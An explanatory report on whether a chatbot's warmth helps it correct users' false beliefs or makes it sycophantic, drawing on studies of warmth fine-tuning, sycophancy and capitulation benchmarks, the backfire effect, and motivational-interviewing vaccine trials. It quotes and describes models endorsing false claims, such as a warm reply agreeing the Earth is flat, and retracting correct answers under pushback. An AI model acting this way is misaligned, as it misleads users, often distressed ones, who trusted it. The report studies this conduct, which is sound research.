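# Can rapport help an AI correct false beliefs without drifting into agreement?

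## What rapport, agreement and correction mean

Many people now bring false beliefs about medicine, history, science and each other to chatbots. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers often give chatbots a friendly manner, which might make a person more willing to accept a correction, or might make the chatbot more likely to agree with the mistake. Psychologists, clinicians and computer scientists have gathered evidence on both possibilities, mostly in separate literatures that use different terms.

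In an example from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, a user mentions feeling down about everything lately, asks whether the Earth is flat, and adds that they think it is. One reply in the paper notes a possible misunderstanding and then plainly corrects the user, saying "The Earth is not flat. It's a sphere." Another expresses sorrow at the user's mood and then agrees, saying "You're right, the Earth is flat!" A reply could also be warm and still correct the user: "I'm sorry, that sounds like a hard stretch. The Earth is round, though. During a lunar eclipse you can see its curved shadow on the Moon. Do you want to talk about what's been getting you down?"

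The warm correction offers the same sympathy as the endorsement and the same facts as the plain correction, so tone and truth can vary separately, at least in theory.

### Validation and endorsement

Validation means acknowledging a person's feelings or reasons without saying that the claim is true. Endorsement means saying or implying that a false claim is true. *Communication in youth mental health clinical encounters* similarly defines validation as understanding and accepting another person's inner experience, "distinct from agreement or approval". *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* explains that patients sometimes treat a feeling as proof of a fact, for example by concluding from their anger that someone else did something wrong. In dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people with severe difficulties in managing emotion, the therapist validates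 the anger by showing how it makes sense in the patient's situation. The therapist also teaches a skill called "check the facts", in which the patient reviews what the other person actually did.

A reply can acknowledge someone's reasons, as well as their feelings, without agreeing with their conclusion. Someone who thinks the Earth is flat may point out that the horizon looks flat from a beach. A reply can agree that it does, then explain why a very large sphere would look that way from the ground.

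Acknowledging a feeling without endorsing a false claim is harder when the feeling depends on the claim. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out the character the AI company Anthropic wants for its Claude models, discusses an owner whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Telling them that nothing could have been done would be comforting but false. The document suggests pointing out that hindsight brings a clarity the owner did not have at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared. Both statements can be true, but responding this way takes more skill than adding a kind sentence to a fact about the Earth.

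A reply can also avoid the claim altogether. Suppose the chatbot answers the flat-Earth message with sympathy alone. It has stated nothing false, yet the user asked a direct question and may well take the silence for assent. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, allow for such cases by sorting replies into seven types, from strong challenge through neutral replies and omission to implicit and explicit validation. (They use "validation" for affirming the claim itself, which is endorsement in the sense used here. Much of the computer science literature does the same, and it is an easy way to misread a result.)

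### Warmth and rapport

Warmth is the set of features in a reply that signal friendliness and good intent, such as empathy, informal wording and validating language. Rapport is a person's feeling of being understood, respected and on good terms with the one they are talking to. *A sequential explanatory mixed-methods study of UK higher education teacher experiences* collects several definitions of rapport, including one by the psychologists Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, who broke it down into mutual attentiveness, positivity and coordination. On their account, rapport exists only between two parties and cannot be a trait of either one.

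An experimenter can add warmth to a text and still fail to produce rapport, because some readers will find the kindness formulaic. A text chatbot also can't nod or use tone of voice, and *Unlikely Storyteller*, on medical advice written by language models, notes that wording and sequence then have to convey nearly all of the empathy. It separates two things that are often treated as one: explicit support, such as offering reassurance, and validation, which presents the emotion as understandable.

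Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent. Their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives the instructions for rewriting ordinary replies as warm ones. The rewriter is told to use caring, personal language, acknowledge feelings, write as if to a trusted friend, and use "we" and contractions. The instructions also require preserving every factual detail, and they do not include agreeing with the user.

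### Sycophancy and capitulation

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which in this report mainly means endorsing their false beliefs. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 discussion by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who described sycophants as people who will do whatever makes you "short-term happy", regardless of the later consequences. Sharma and colleagues later gave the definition that became widely used, a tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones.

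Agreement alone is not sycophancy, since a user who says that the Earth is round should be told that they are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply is sycophantic if it meets all of three conditions. The user must give a cue, such as a stated belief or a leading question, the reply must shift toward that cue, and the shift must damage the reply's epistemic integrity, for instance by weakening its factual grounding or leaving out a needed correction. The warm endorsement of the flat Earth meets all three. The warm correction fails the second, because a friendly tone alone does not count as a shift.

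If a model gives everyone the same wrong answer, the error comes from ignorance rather than flattery. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore analyses only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. It also treats praise of the user separately from agreement with the user's claim. This separation matters for any test of warmth because a warm reply may compliment someone's curiosity while correcting them, and a measure that mixes praise with agreement would score that reply as partly sycophantic.

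Capitulation is giving up a correct position under social or emotional pressure and without new evidence. For example, a model answers a factual question correctly, the user objects, and the model retracts its answer. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that the user who doubts a correct answer is the one least equipped to notice that the retraction is wrong, which makes capitulation worse than an ordinary error.

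A model should still change its answer when it has reason to. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures unwarranted and warranted changes on different questions. When the model's first answer is right, the paper tests whether the model abandons it after pushback that contains no information. When the first answer is wrong, the paper tests whether the model adopts the right one when given evidence. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on the first test and fail the second.

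### Two questions and their measures

Rapport helps an AI correct a person's false belief only if the AI stays truthful when it is warm, and its warmth moves the belief further toward the truth than the same correction would without it.

An invented example shows why it matters both how often a chatbot corrects users and how much its corrections change their beliefs. Suppose a plain chatbot corrects 95 of 100 mistaken users and endorses the mistakes of the other 5. Each correction lowers a user's confidence in the mistake by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and an endorsement from any chatbot raises it by 5, so confidence falls by an average of 9.25 points. A warm chatbot corrects only 85 users and endorses the mistakes of 15. If its corrections lower confidence by 12 points, the average fall is 9.45, and it does slightly better than the plain chatbot. If they lower it by 11, the average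 fall is 8.6, and it does worse. The average also doesn't show which 15 users had their mistakes endorsed, which matters a good deal if they are the ones in distress.

Researchers answer the first question by testing the model without human participants. They ask it questions with known answers and count the errors, then repeat the questions with a false belief attached. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, ask for the capital of France and add that the user thinks it is London. Suppose a model errs on 10% of plain questions and 20% of those with a false belief, while a warmer version errs on 14% and 34%. The rise from 10% to 14% is four percentage points (the difference between the two percentages), or a 40% relative increase. The false belief adds 10 points to the original model's error rate and 20 to the warmer model's. Warmth has therefore made the model somewhat less accurate in general,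 and has added another 10 points of error that appear only when the user states a false belief.

Tests of capitulation need one more precaution, because models sometimes change their answers for no reason at all. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, present a short moral account, such as that of someone who baked peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and write the assistant's first verdict themselves. The user then either disagrees or makes an idle remark about having looked at the question again that evening. Capitulation is the difference:

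capitulation = share of verdicts reversed after disagreement − share reversed after the idle remark

If a model reverses 60% of its verdicts under disagreement and 40% after the idle remark, the pressure accounts for the difference of 20 percentage points. Huang and Cai run every account with both verdicts planted, so their figure includes reversals of wrong verdicts as well as right ones, which makes it broader than capitulation in the strict sense.

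Answering the second question requires human participants, who rate their confidence in a claim from 0 to 100, have a conversation or read a text, and then rate it again. Belief correction is the drop in their rating. A drop from 80 to 60 may not be entirely due to the conversation, because people give slightly different numbers when asked twice, and some guess what the experimenter hopes to see. Researchers therefore use a control group of similar people who chat about an unrelated subject. If ratings fall by an average of 3 points in the control group and 20 in the group that received the correction, researchers attribute 17 points to the correction.

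That control group shows whether correction works, but testing whether warmth works requires a comparison group that receives the same facts in a plain tone. Many studies have only the first kind of control.

Studies also use different scales, so researchers often convert results into a standardized effect size. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. If the warm group ends up 5 points lower than the plain group and the standard deviation is 25 points, the effect size is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

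When researchers write the warm and plain texts themselves, the warm version stays accurate because they wrote it that way. Such an experiment can therefore answer only the second question, while a benchmark run on models alone can answer only the first.

### How developers train a chat model

Developers build a chat model in stages, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer adjusts the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert shows a large pretrained model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produces George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida,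 an executive order and an internet gambling law.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. The model does the same prediction task, but on example questions with good replies. It learns to respond as an assistant and picks up the manner of the examples. Warmth fine-tuning uses the same procedure with replies rewritten to sound warmer.

In the third stage, the developer trains the model on human preferences. Raters compare two or more replies to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any reply by how much raters would probably like it. The chat model then generates many replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. (Some methods skip the reward model and learn from the choices directly.) At this stage, the training objective, the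 quantity that training pushes the model to increase, is predicted approval. Truth counts to the extent that raters notice it and care about it. Many developers add further training on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but few conversations about a user's beliefs can be checked this way.

Lambert gives two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one tells the user to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one calls the panic a normal reaction and recommends one quick run-through and some rest. The advice is nearly the same, so a rater who prefers the warm reply rewards only its style. With the flat-Earth message, what the rater rewards depends on which replies are compared. A rater given a plain correction and a warm endorsement of the belief has to choose between truth and kindness, but if both replies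 are warm and only one is correct, the rater can choose the correct one without giving up kindness.

### Why warmth might help and why it might harm

The argument for warmth is that it makes listeners less defensive. People who feel pushed tend to push back, which psychologists call reactance, and Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that heavy-handed guidance from an AI can trigger it. Someone defending their dignity has less attention for the evidence. *The who and what of validation* describes a related theory from therapy, that validation makes learning easier by reducing the intensity of negative emotion. Motivational interviewing, a counselling method that uses empathic listening to draw out a person's own reasons for change, relies on a similar idea.

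The argument also depends on trust. Few people can check the shape of the Earth or the safety of a vaccine from scratch, so people rely on sources that seem to mean them well. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* cites the clinician John Livesley's view that validating responses strengthen the alliance between therapist and patient.

These theories come from treatment, which differs considerably from a conversation with a chatbot. Patients have usually sought help, and the goal is to change feelings or behaviour. A person who is calmer and more trusting may still see no reason to give up a belief about vaccines. If rapport gives a chatbot's corrections more weight, it presumably does the same for the chatbot's endorsements.

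The argument that warmth harms correction concerns its effect on the speaker. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people soften hard truths, tell white lies and avoid directness to protect a relationship, and that they find it hardest to be blunt with a struggling friend. Language models learn from text people wrote. If warm wording and avoiding contradiction often occur together in that text, training a model to use warm wording may also teach it to avoid contradiction, even when the instructions ask it to keep the facts unchanged. Ratings could add to the problem. Anderson and colleagues argue that when raters reward affirmation, models learn to confuse empathic support with endorsement. How much each stage of training contributes is unsettled, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat the source of sycophancy as unresolved.

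This argument does not show that warmth must lead to falsehood. Good doctors deliver bad news kindly, and the training text includes their words too. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to meet a stricter standard of honesty than most people do, with no white lies even about an unwanted gift, and to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". This is a developer's aim, and they concede in the same document that training is difficult and that Claude might not always meet it.

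## Correction experiments and the disputed backfire effect

A chatbot would need to build rapport before correcting anyone if plain corrections made people believe a mistake more strongly. If plain corrections usually work, rapport can at most improve on them, and developers have to weigh that improvement against the risk that the chatbot will agree with false beliefs. Researchers were studying plain corrections long before chatbots were common, mostly by giving people short texts about politics, vaccines or science and asking what they believed afterwards.

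A backfire effect occurs when a correction leaves people believing the false claim more strongly than before. The idea became famous through a few small experiments on American students, but researchers have mostly failed to find the effect in later experiments with far more participants.

### The original experiments

In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave undergraduates at a Catholic university in the Midwest mock news articles, each containing a misleading claim by a politician. They pieced the articles together from real ones where they could, and randomly chose which students would also read a correction. They then asked all the students to rate their agreement with the claim from 1 to 5.

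In the first experiment, in fall 2005, 130 students read about a campaign speech in which President George W. Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some read a version with a correction, which said an official report had found that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction, and no active program to make them, just before the US invasion. Among conservatives, 32% of those who saw no correction agreed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 64% of those who saw one. Among the other students, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% agreed with it.

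Nyhan and Reifler suggest that people who meet an unwelcome fact argue against it in their heads by calling up reasons for their original view. If they argue hard enough, they may end up with more of those reasons in mind than they started with. Rapport is supposed to reduce this defensiveness.

The Iraq result comes from only 33 conservatives across both groups, so a few different answers would have changed the percentages substantially. In spring 2006 the researchers gave 197 new students a simplified version of the Iraq article, and this time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons. A correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue backfired, raising agreement among conservatives from 36% to 67%. A correction of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research reduced belief among moderates and conservatives but had no clear effect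 on liberals, the group most inclined to believe it. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, counts five experiments in all, with backfire in two.

The second round also included a crude test of whether the source matters. Some students saw the articles attributed to the New York Times, which many conservatives distrust, and others saw them attributed to Fox News. The attribution made no detectable difference to how well the corrections worked. Nyhan and Reifler thought that a name at the top of a page might be too subtle to have an effect, and seeing a news outlet's name is also very different from having rapport with someone.

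### The vaccine-message trial

*Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial conducted in the summer of 2011 with a nationally representative sample of 1,759 American parents. Each parent read one of four messages in favour of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine or, as a control, a text about feeding birds. One message, adapted from the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, explained that there is no good evidence that the vaccine causes autism.

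This message reduced belief in the false claim, but it also reduced some parents' willingness to vaccinate, which it was meant to encourage. Among the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, the estimated share who strongly agreed that some vaccines cause autism in healthy children fell from 8.9% to 5.1%, while the estimated share who said they were very likely to give the vaccine to a future child fell from 70% to 45%.

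Nyhan and colleagues suspect that the parents defended their unease about vaccines by thinking of other reasons for it. They did not measure those reasons, and they recorded parents' intentions to vaccinate rather than actual vaccinations. Still, if they had asked only about autism, they would have reported that the correction worked.

Two of the other messages appealed to emotion, and both did worse than the bird text on a question about false or exaggerated dangers. After reading a mother's account of her baby's hospital stay with measles, 13.8% of parents thought serious side effects from the vaccine very likely, compared with 7.7% in the control group (again estimated for the least favourable third). Pictures of sick children raised strong agreement with the autism claim from 8.9% to 12.6%. The messages were frightening rather than warm, so they don't test rapport, but they show that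 making a health message more emotional can increase the beliefs it is meant to reduce.

### Larger tests

Wood and Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016) tested for backfire on polarised issues, where it would be expected. Across five experiments with more than 10,100 participants and 52 issues, no correction produced it. Corrections improved accuracy on 85% of the issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives, according to *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) on the psychology blog Mind Hacks. Partisanship still mattered, however, and the researchers told the journalism institute Poynter (2016) that people are especially happy to accept a correction that contradicts the other side.

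Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, describe Wood and Porter's work a little differently. They say it tested 36 versions of the original design and found backfire in one. With that many tests, a single backfire result could easily occur by chance.

Guess and Coppock's three experiments dealt with political opinions, which one might expect people to defend harder than isolated facts. The first had 2,122 American participants and took place within weeks of the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016. About two thirds of them saw invented research findings for or against gun control, and the rest saw none. In the second, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage, and in the third, 686 people read two research summaries on whether the death penalty deters crime (both counts are as corrected in *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*). The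 researchers estimated the effect of evidence on each side separately for supporters and opponents of each policy. Of the 24 estimates, 23 were in the direction of the evidence.

The gun control findings barely changed anyone's preferred policies, but the death penalty summaries had a larger effect. People who read two reports that executions reduce crime scored about one point higher on a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence than people who read two reports that executions increase crime. The gap was almost the same for supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

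The average can move in the right direction even when some people move the wrong way. If 90 people lower their confidence in a false belief by 10 points and 10 people raise theirs by 10, the average still falls by 8. Guess and Coppock accept that they cannot rule this out, although they searched statistically across party, ideology and several other traits and found nobody whose estimated reaction was reliably opposite to the evidence.

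They also concede that reading a dry summary of a study is unlike arguing with an opponent, and speculate that evidence could push two sides further apart when they routinely insult each other. Their experiments did not test this speculation, but it may be the best remaining reason to think that how a correction is delivered could determine whether it backfires. A plain chatbot, however, is usually impersonal rather than insulting.

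### How an unreliable measure can look like backfire

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, offer a reason backfire appears in some studies and not in others. People do not always answer the same question the same way, and the less consistent their answers are, the more of them will seem to believe a claim more strongly after a correction.

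Suppose 100 people each have a real confidence of 50 out of 100 in some false claim, but answer surveys carelessly, saying 30 half the time and 70 the other half. On the first survey, about 50 people say 30. On a second survey, with no correction in between, about 25 of those 50 say 70. The group's average has risen from 30 to about 50, although nobody has changed their mind. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People with an unusually low first score tend to score closer to the average the next time.

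Now suppose a correction lowers everyone's real confidence by 5 points, so that the second answers are 25 or 65. About 25 people go from 30 to 65. A researcher who counted individual rises would conclude that the correction had backfired for a quarter of the participants, even though it had worked on all of them. If the measure were steadier, and people answered 48 or 52 before the correction and 43 or 47 after it, nobody's rating would rise.

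Swire-Thompson and colleagues looked for this pattern in two experiments, with 388 and 532 participants. People rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10. Some claims were politically charged, such as one about the gender pay gap, and others were trivial, such as the claim that Marmite, a British yeast spread, consists mainly of meat. Only one of two groups then read corrections. Three weeks later everyone rated the claims again, and the researchers counted rises of two points or more.

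In the first experiment, ratings of the average claim rose for about 13% of the people who had read the correction, compared with 24% of those who had not, so the rises after correction are not evidence of backfire. The second experiment found a similar gap. Claims with less consistent ratings showed more apparent backfire (the correlations between consistency and backfire were −0.61 and −0.73). Claims that people thought important, or believed strongly beforehand, did not backfire more often, which counts against the theory that corrections backfire because people defend their worldview.

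Regression to the mean cannot directly explain Nyhan and Reifler's results, because they asked each student only once and compared randomly assigned groups. But when a study asks a few dozen people a single question, careless answers can still produce a large difference between two groups by chance. In an earlier review, Swire-Thompson and two colleagues found that 81% of reported backfire effects came from single questions, although these made up only half of the measures they reviewed.

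Among people who read no corrections, ratings of the false claims rose slightly on average, probably because a claim seems truer the second time someone reads it. A correction usually has to repeat the claim it denies, so it might spread a myth to people who had never heard it. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three experiments with 1,156 people in total. In one invented news report, a football team leaves out its star player, and the chairman explains that this was not because of a failed drug test. Readers who had never heard the drug-test rumour did not rely on it more after reading the denial, either immediately or a week later. The third experiment used reports chosen to make readers doubt the correction, and found mixed evidence of backfire. A chatbot's corrections might therefore be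 more likely to backfire if people distrust it than if they merely find it cold.

### The size of the effect and how long it lasts

Researchers have not agreed on how much a correction lowers belief. In 2023, Chan and Albarracín published a meta-analysis that combined 245 effects from 75 studies on correcting misinformation about science. The average standardized effect was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero (−0.04 to 0.26). They concluded that attempts to debunk such misinformation were "on average, not successful".

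*Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) disputes that conclusion. The statistics blog Data Colada also disputed it in June 2025, arguing that the average mixes two opposite kinds of result. Some studies compare corrected people with people who got the misinformation but no correction, which measures how much the correction helped. Others compare corrected people with people who never met the misinformation, which measures how much of its effect remained after the correction. The blog compares this to a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five still to lose would suggest that the diet had no effect, even though the dieter lost weight.

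The same arithmetic applies to beliefs. Suppose people who never hear a rumour rate its likelihood at 20 out of 100, those who hear it rate it at 60, and those who hear it and then a correction rate it at 40. The correction has removed 20 of the 40 points the rumour added, and 20 remain. Entering these as +20 and −20 gives an average of zero.

Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the original data and code and got the same main results, though some of their robustness checks came out differently. The dispute is therefore mainly about which comparisons belong in one average. In their *Reply to* Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracín (2025) describe combining several research traditions, including studies of debunking and of the "continued influence" of misinformation after a correction. Measuring how far a correction lowers belief requires a comparison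 with uncorrected people, so 0.11 is a poor estimate of that effect.

Nyhan's review cites other meta-analyses in which corrections are moderately effective, with smaller effects for real-world politics. He warns that even these estimates may be too high, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found a much larger effect. Three weeks after the corrections, people's average belief was about 1.2 standard deviations below the first ratings of the uncorrected group. This figure overstates the effect to expect for any single claim, because averaging 21 ratings per person cancels much of the noise and shrinks the standard deviation. Beliefs about everyday topics such as Marmite are also easier to give up than beliefs about a war.

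The effects of corrections also fade. In Guess and Coppock's minimum wage and death penalty experiments, the effects were still present after at least ten days but somewhat weaker. *You don’t have to tell a story!*, which found no support for the idea that corrections work better as narratives, also reports weaker effects after a delay. Participants' scores on a memory test fell from 0.81 to 0.62 over the same delay, and the paper attributes both declines to ordinary forgetting. If that is right, reminding people of a correction may do more to preserve its effect than delivering it kindly.

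Nyhan uses this fading to explain why false beliefs can last for years even though corrections work. In April 2011 President Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate to answer the rumour that he was born abroad. Belief that he was born in the United States rose at once but was back at its earlier level by 2012. Politicians and media outlets that people trust also keep repeating the claims that suit their side, so people go on hearing the original error after a single correction.

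Most people also never see the correction. In the weeks before the 2016 US election, only 3% of the people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. A chatbot is better placed than a newspaper to deliver a correction, because the person who holds the false belief has just typed it in. This advantage disappears if the chatbot agrees with them, so sycophancy does more harm than we would conclude from the persuasion experiments alone.

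### What rapport could still change

Since backfire is rare, a chatbot doesn't need rapport before it can correct someone. There may be exceptions, but they give only limited reason to make every reply warmer. Readers who already distrust the correction may be one exception, and the most conspiracy-minded people may be another. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a study in which believers examined their own reasons and doubts. It raises the possibility that such reflection strengthens conspiracy beliefs in the most conspiracy-minded people.

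Corrections more often fail to change a belief than strengthen it, and people sometimes mistake that failure for backfire. The correction about stem cell research left liberals' belief in a ban unchanged rather than strengthening it. Rapport could help if such people understood the evidence but doubted the good faith of whoever presented it. It would do little for someone who did not follow the argument or forgot it two weeks later.

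Someone can also accept a correction and resent the person who made it. Nyhan notes that people sometimes update their factual beliefs while expressing distrust of the information they have just learned. A survey can miss the effects of this resentment because an irritated participant still finishes the questions and collects the payment, whereas an irritated chatbot user can close the window or ask a more agreeable chatbot. Rapport might keep that person talking long enough to hear the evidence and make them more likely to return with their next question. An experiment that presents one text and then measures belief can't test either effect.

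The fall in intended vaccination is a different case, because the correction succeeded on the belief it addressed. It is unclear whether the effect is real. Guess and Coppock note that Nyhan and Reifler found the same thing in a 2015 experiment on the flu vaccine, but Swire-Thompson and colleagues list Haglin's replication of Nyhan and Reifler's work, *The limitations of the backfire effect* (2017), among the failures to find backfire. If the effect is real, parents had other worries that even a better message about autism would not have addressed. Someone would have had to ask the parents about those worries, as counsellors do in motivational interviewing.

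## Trials of motivational interviewing

In motivational interviewing, a counsellor asks why someone is hesitating before offering any facts, and offers the facts only if the person agrees to hear them. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed the method for people with drinking and drug problems. Counsellors have since used it to help people stop smoking, eat better and exercise more, and nurses, midwives and doctors now use it with patients who are unsure about vaccines. Many of these patients believe something false, so a warm chatbot would face a similar task. In several trials, motivational interviewing made people more willing to vaccinate, but researchers seldom measured whether the false beliefs went away.

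### The method

An ambivalent smoker may want to live longer but also enjoy smoking. If a doctor argues for quitting, the smoker tends to answer with reasons for carrying on, and may come away more convinced by them. Miller and Rollnick call the urge to correct people the "righting reflex" and teach counsellors to resist it. The counsellor tries to get the smoker to voice the reasons for quitting, which practitioners call "change talk", on the theory that people find their own arguments more persuasive than a doctor's.

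*A postpartum vaccination promotion intervention using motivational interviewing techniques* (Gagneur, Lemaître and colleagues, 2018) lists five skills. The counsellor asks open questions, which need more than a yes or no. An affirmation recognises something good about the person, such as the effort they have put into a decision. In reflective listening, the counsellor restates what the person has said, sometimes with a guess at the feeling behind it, so that the person can confirm or correct it. A summary gathers several of the person's statements, including any change talk. Finally, the counsellor gives information or advice only with permission. The counsellor also helps the person notice any gap between what they are doing and what they want.

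In motivational interviewing, the counsellor favours a particular outcome. A midwife who uses the method with new mothers, for example, hopes they will vaccinate and steers the conversation that way. *Communicating with parents about vaccination*, a framework for health professionals, calls this a guiding style, as opposed to a directing one, and recommends it for people who are ambivalent or resistant to change.

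People who feel lectured may stop listening or leave. This is a better reason to be sparing with facts than the danger of backfire, which some advocates cite. *The AIMS approach*, a guide to vaccine conversations, cites warnings that "data dumping" can strengthen hesitancy. But backfire is rare, and the experiment in *Correcting vaccine misinformation* did not reproduce it with the kinds of vaccine message that had seemed to backfire in a 2017 study.

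### A vaccine conversation, turn by turn

*Pediatric Vaccine Hesitancy in the United States* (Kaushik, Fomicheva and colleagues, 2025) gives doctors sample wording for each step. The invented conversation below applies the paper's guide to a mother who believes that the MMR vaccine causes autism.

The nurse starts with an open question, "What worries you about this vaccine?" The mother answers that her cousin's son got an autism diagnosis a month after his injection. If the nurse had only asked, "Are you worried?", the mother might have said yes and never mentioned the boy.

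The nurse then offers an affirmation: "You're taking a lot of care over this." This describes the mother, so its truth doesn't depend on whether the vaccine causes autism. "You were right to be suspicious" would also compliment her, but it would endorse the claim.

The nurse then responds with a reflection, "You're afraid that the injection could give her autism." This describes a fear that the mother can agree she has. A slightly different reflection, "You don't want the vaccine to do to her what it did to him," would accept as fact that the vaccine harmed him.

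The nurse now asks, "What would be good about her having it?" The mother says that measles went round her nephew's nursery in the spring and that he spent three nights in hospital. This is change talk, so the nurse asks her to say more, then summarises: "So your cousin's son makes you worry about autism, and you've also seen how ill measles made your nephew, and you don't want that for her."

So far the nurse hasn't disputed anything. She asks, "Would it be all right if I told you what researchers found when they looked into autism?" The mother says yes. The nurse explains that the signs of autism often become noticeable at about the age when children get this vaccine, so some children will be diagnosed soon after the vaccine by coincidence. Studies of hundreds of thousands of children have found that autism is just as common among those who never had the vaccine. She asks what the mother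 makes of that, and tells her that the decision is hers.

The nurse has accepted the mother's fear, her motives and her right to decide without agreeing with the claim about autism, but she corrected that claim in only one turn, and only because the mother let her. If the mother had said no, the nurse would have left the false belief uncorrected, though she still wouldn't have endorsed it. The mother might also vaccinate because of her nephew while still believing that the vaccine sometimes causes autism, and a trial that counted vaccinations would record this as a success.

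Practitioners disagree about how much correction the method allows. Kaushik and colleagues describe a counsellor who gently offers corrections when invited. In *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training*, Holford, Anderson and colleagues (2026) write that motivational interviewing does not address misinformation, and that health professionals have asked for training that does.

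### Trials in maternity wards

Gagneur and colleagues tested motivational interviewing at a hospital in Sherbrooke, Quebec. A research assistant had one conversation of about 20 minutes with each mother in the interview group, a day or two after the birth. According to the regional vaccination registry, 75.9% of the 1,140 babies in that group had received all their recommended vaccines at seven months, compared with 68.6% of the 1,249 babies in the comparison group. The gap was 3.2 percentage points at three months, 4.9 at five and 7.3 at seven. Gagneur's (2018) slides about a follow-up by Lemaitre and colleagues still show a difference at 24 months, with figures of 79.4% and 74.3%.

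The study's weakness is that the team did not assign mothers to the groups at random. The comparison group was made up of mothers the team had not approached, and it differed from the interview group from the start. 13.8% of its babies had spent time in the neonatal ward, compared with 4.5% in the interview group, and 58.0% had an older sibling, compared with 51.5%. Gagneur and colleagues suggest that the siblings may have hidden part of the effect, because in their earlier work, mothers who already had children had stronger intentions to vaccinate. But in this study, babies with older siblings were about 11% less likely to have all their vaccines at seven months, which would make the comparison group look worse and the effect look larger.

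After the researchers adjusted for these differences, babies in the interview group were still 8% more likely to have all their vaccines (95% confidence interval 3% to 14%). But they could adjust only for what they had recorded, and mothers who agree to discuss vaccines with a stranger may be keener on vaccines to begin with. To check for this bias, the researchers looked at babies whose mothers had refused or missed the session. These babies' vaccination rates did not differ significantly from those of the comparison group. This is some evidence against the bias, although the two groups contained only 167 and 203 babies.

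Gagneur, Battista and colleagues (2019), in *Promoting vaccination in maternity wards*, studied several Quebec hospitals. They compared mothers' answers before and after the motivational interview, without a control group, and found that hesitancy fell by 40%. Quebec had already begun extending the programme to all its maternity wards in 2017.

In *A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews*, Verger, Cogordan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 733 mothers in Marseille and Toulon, France, to a conversation with a midwife or a four-page leaflet. Three midwives held the conversations, which lasted 10 to 30 minutes. They had taken an online course and a two-and-a-half-day workshop, then practised for a month with feedback on a recording. They were told to begin by listening, without trying to correct or argue, and to give information later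 if the mother agreed.

Before and after, the mothers filled in a 13-question survey that scored their hesitancy from 0 to 100. The average score fell from 34.8 to 23.4 in the interview group and from 33.2 to 27.6 among mothers who received only the leaflet. About half of the interview group's improvement would therefore probably have happened without the interview, and the researchers put the interview's net effect at 5.8 points.

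The standard deviation of the scores was about 21 points, so the standardized effect is a little under 0.3, which is small by the usual rule of thumb. Changing one of the 13 answers from hesitant to confident lowers a mother's score by 7.7 points, which is more than the average effect. The effect was larger among the most hesitant mothers (9.9 points) and those with no education beyond high school (9.3 points). The leaflet had no significant effect on the less educated group, perhaps because it cannot be adapted to each mother as a midwife's explanation can.

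Mothers also rated, from 1 to 10, how sure they were that they would vaccinate their baby at two months. This rating rose from 8.3 to 9.0 in the interview group and from 8.7 to 8.8 in the leaflet group. The researchers report a net gain of 0.6 points, but much of it reflects the interview group's lower starting point, since the two groups ended only 0.2 points apart. The researchers did not use vaccination records because few parents skip the 11 vaccines that French law requires for children entering daycare and school.

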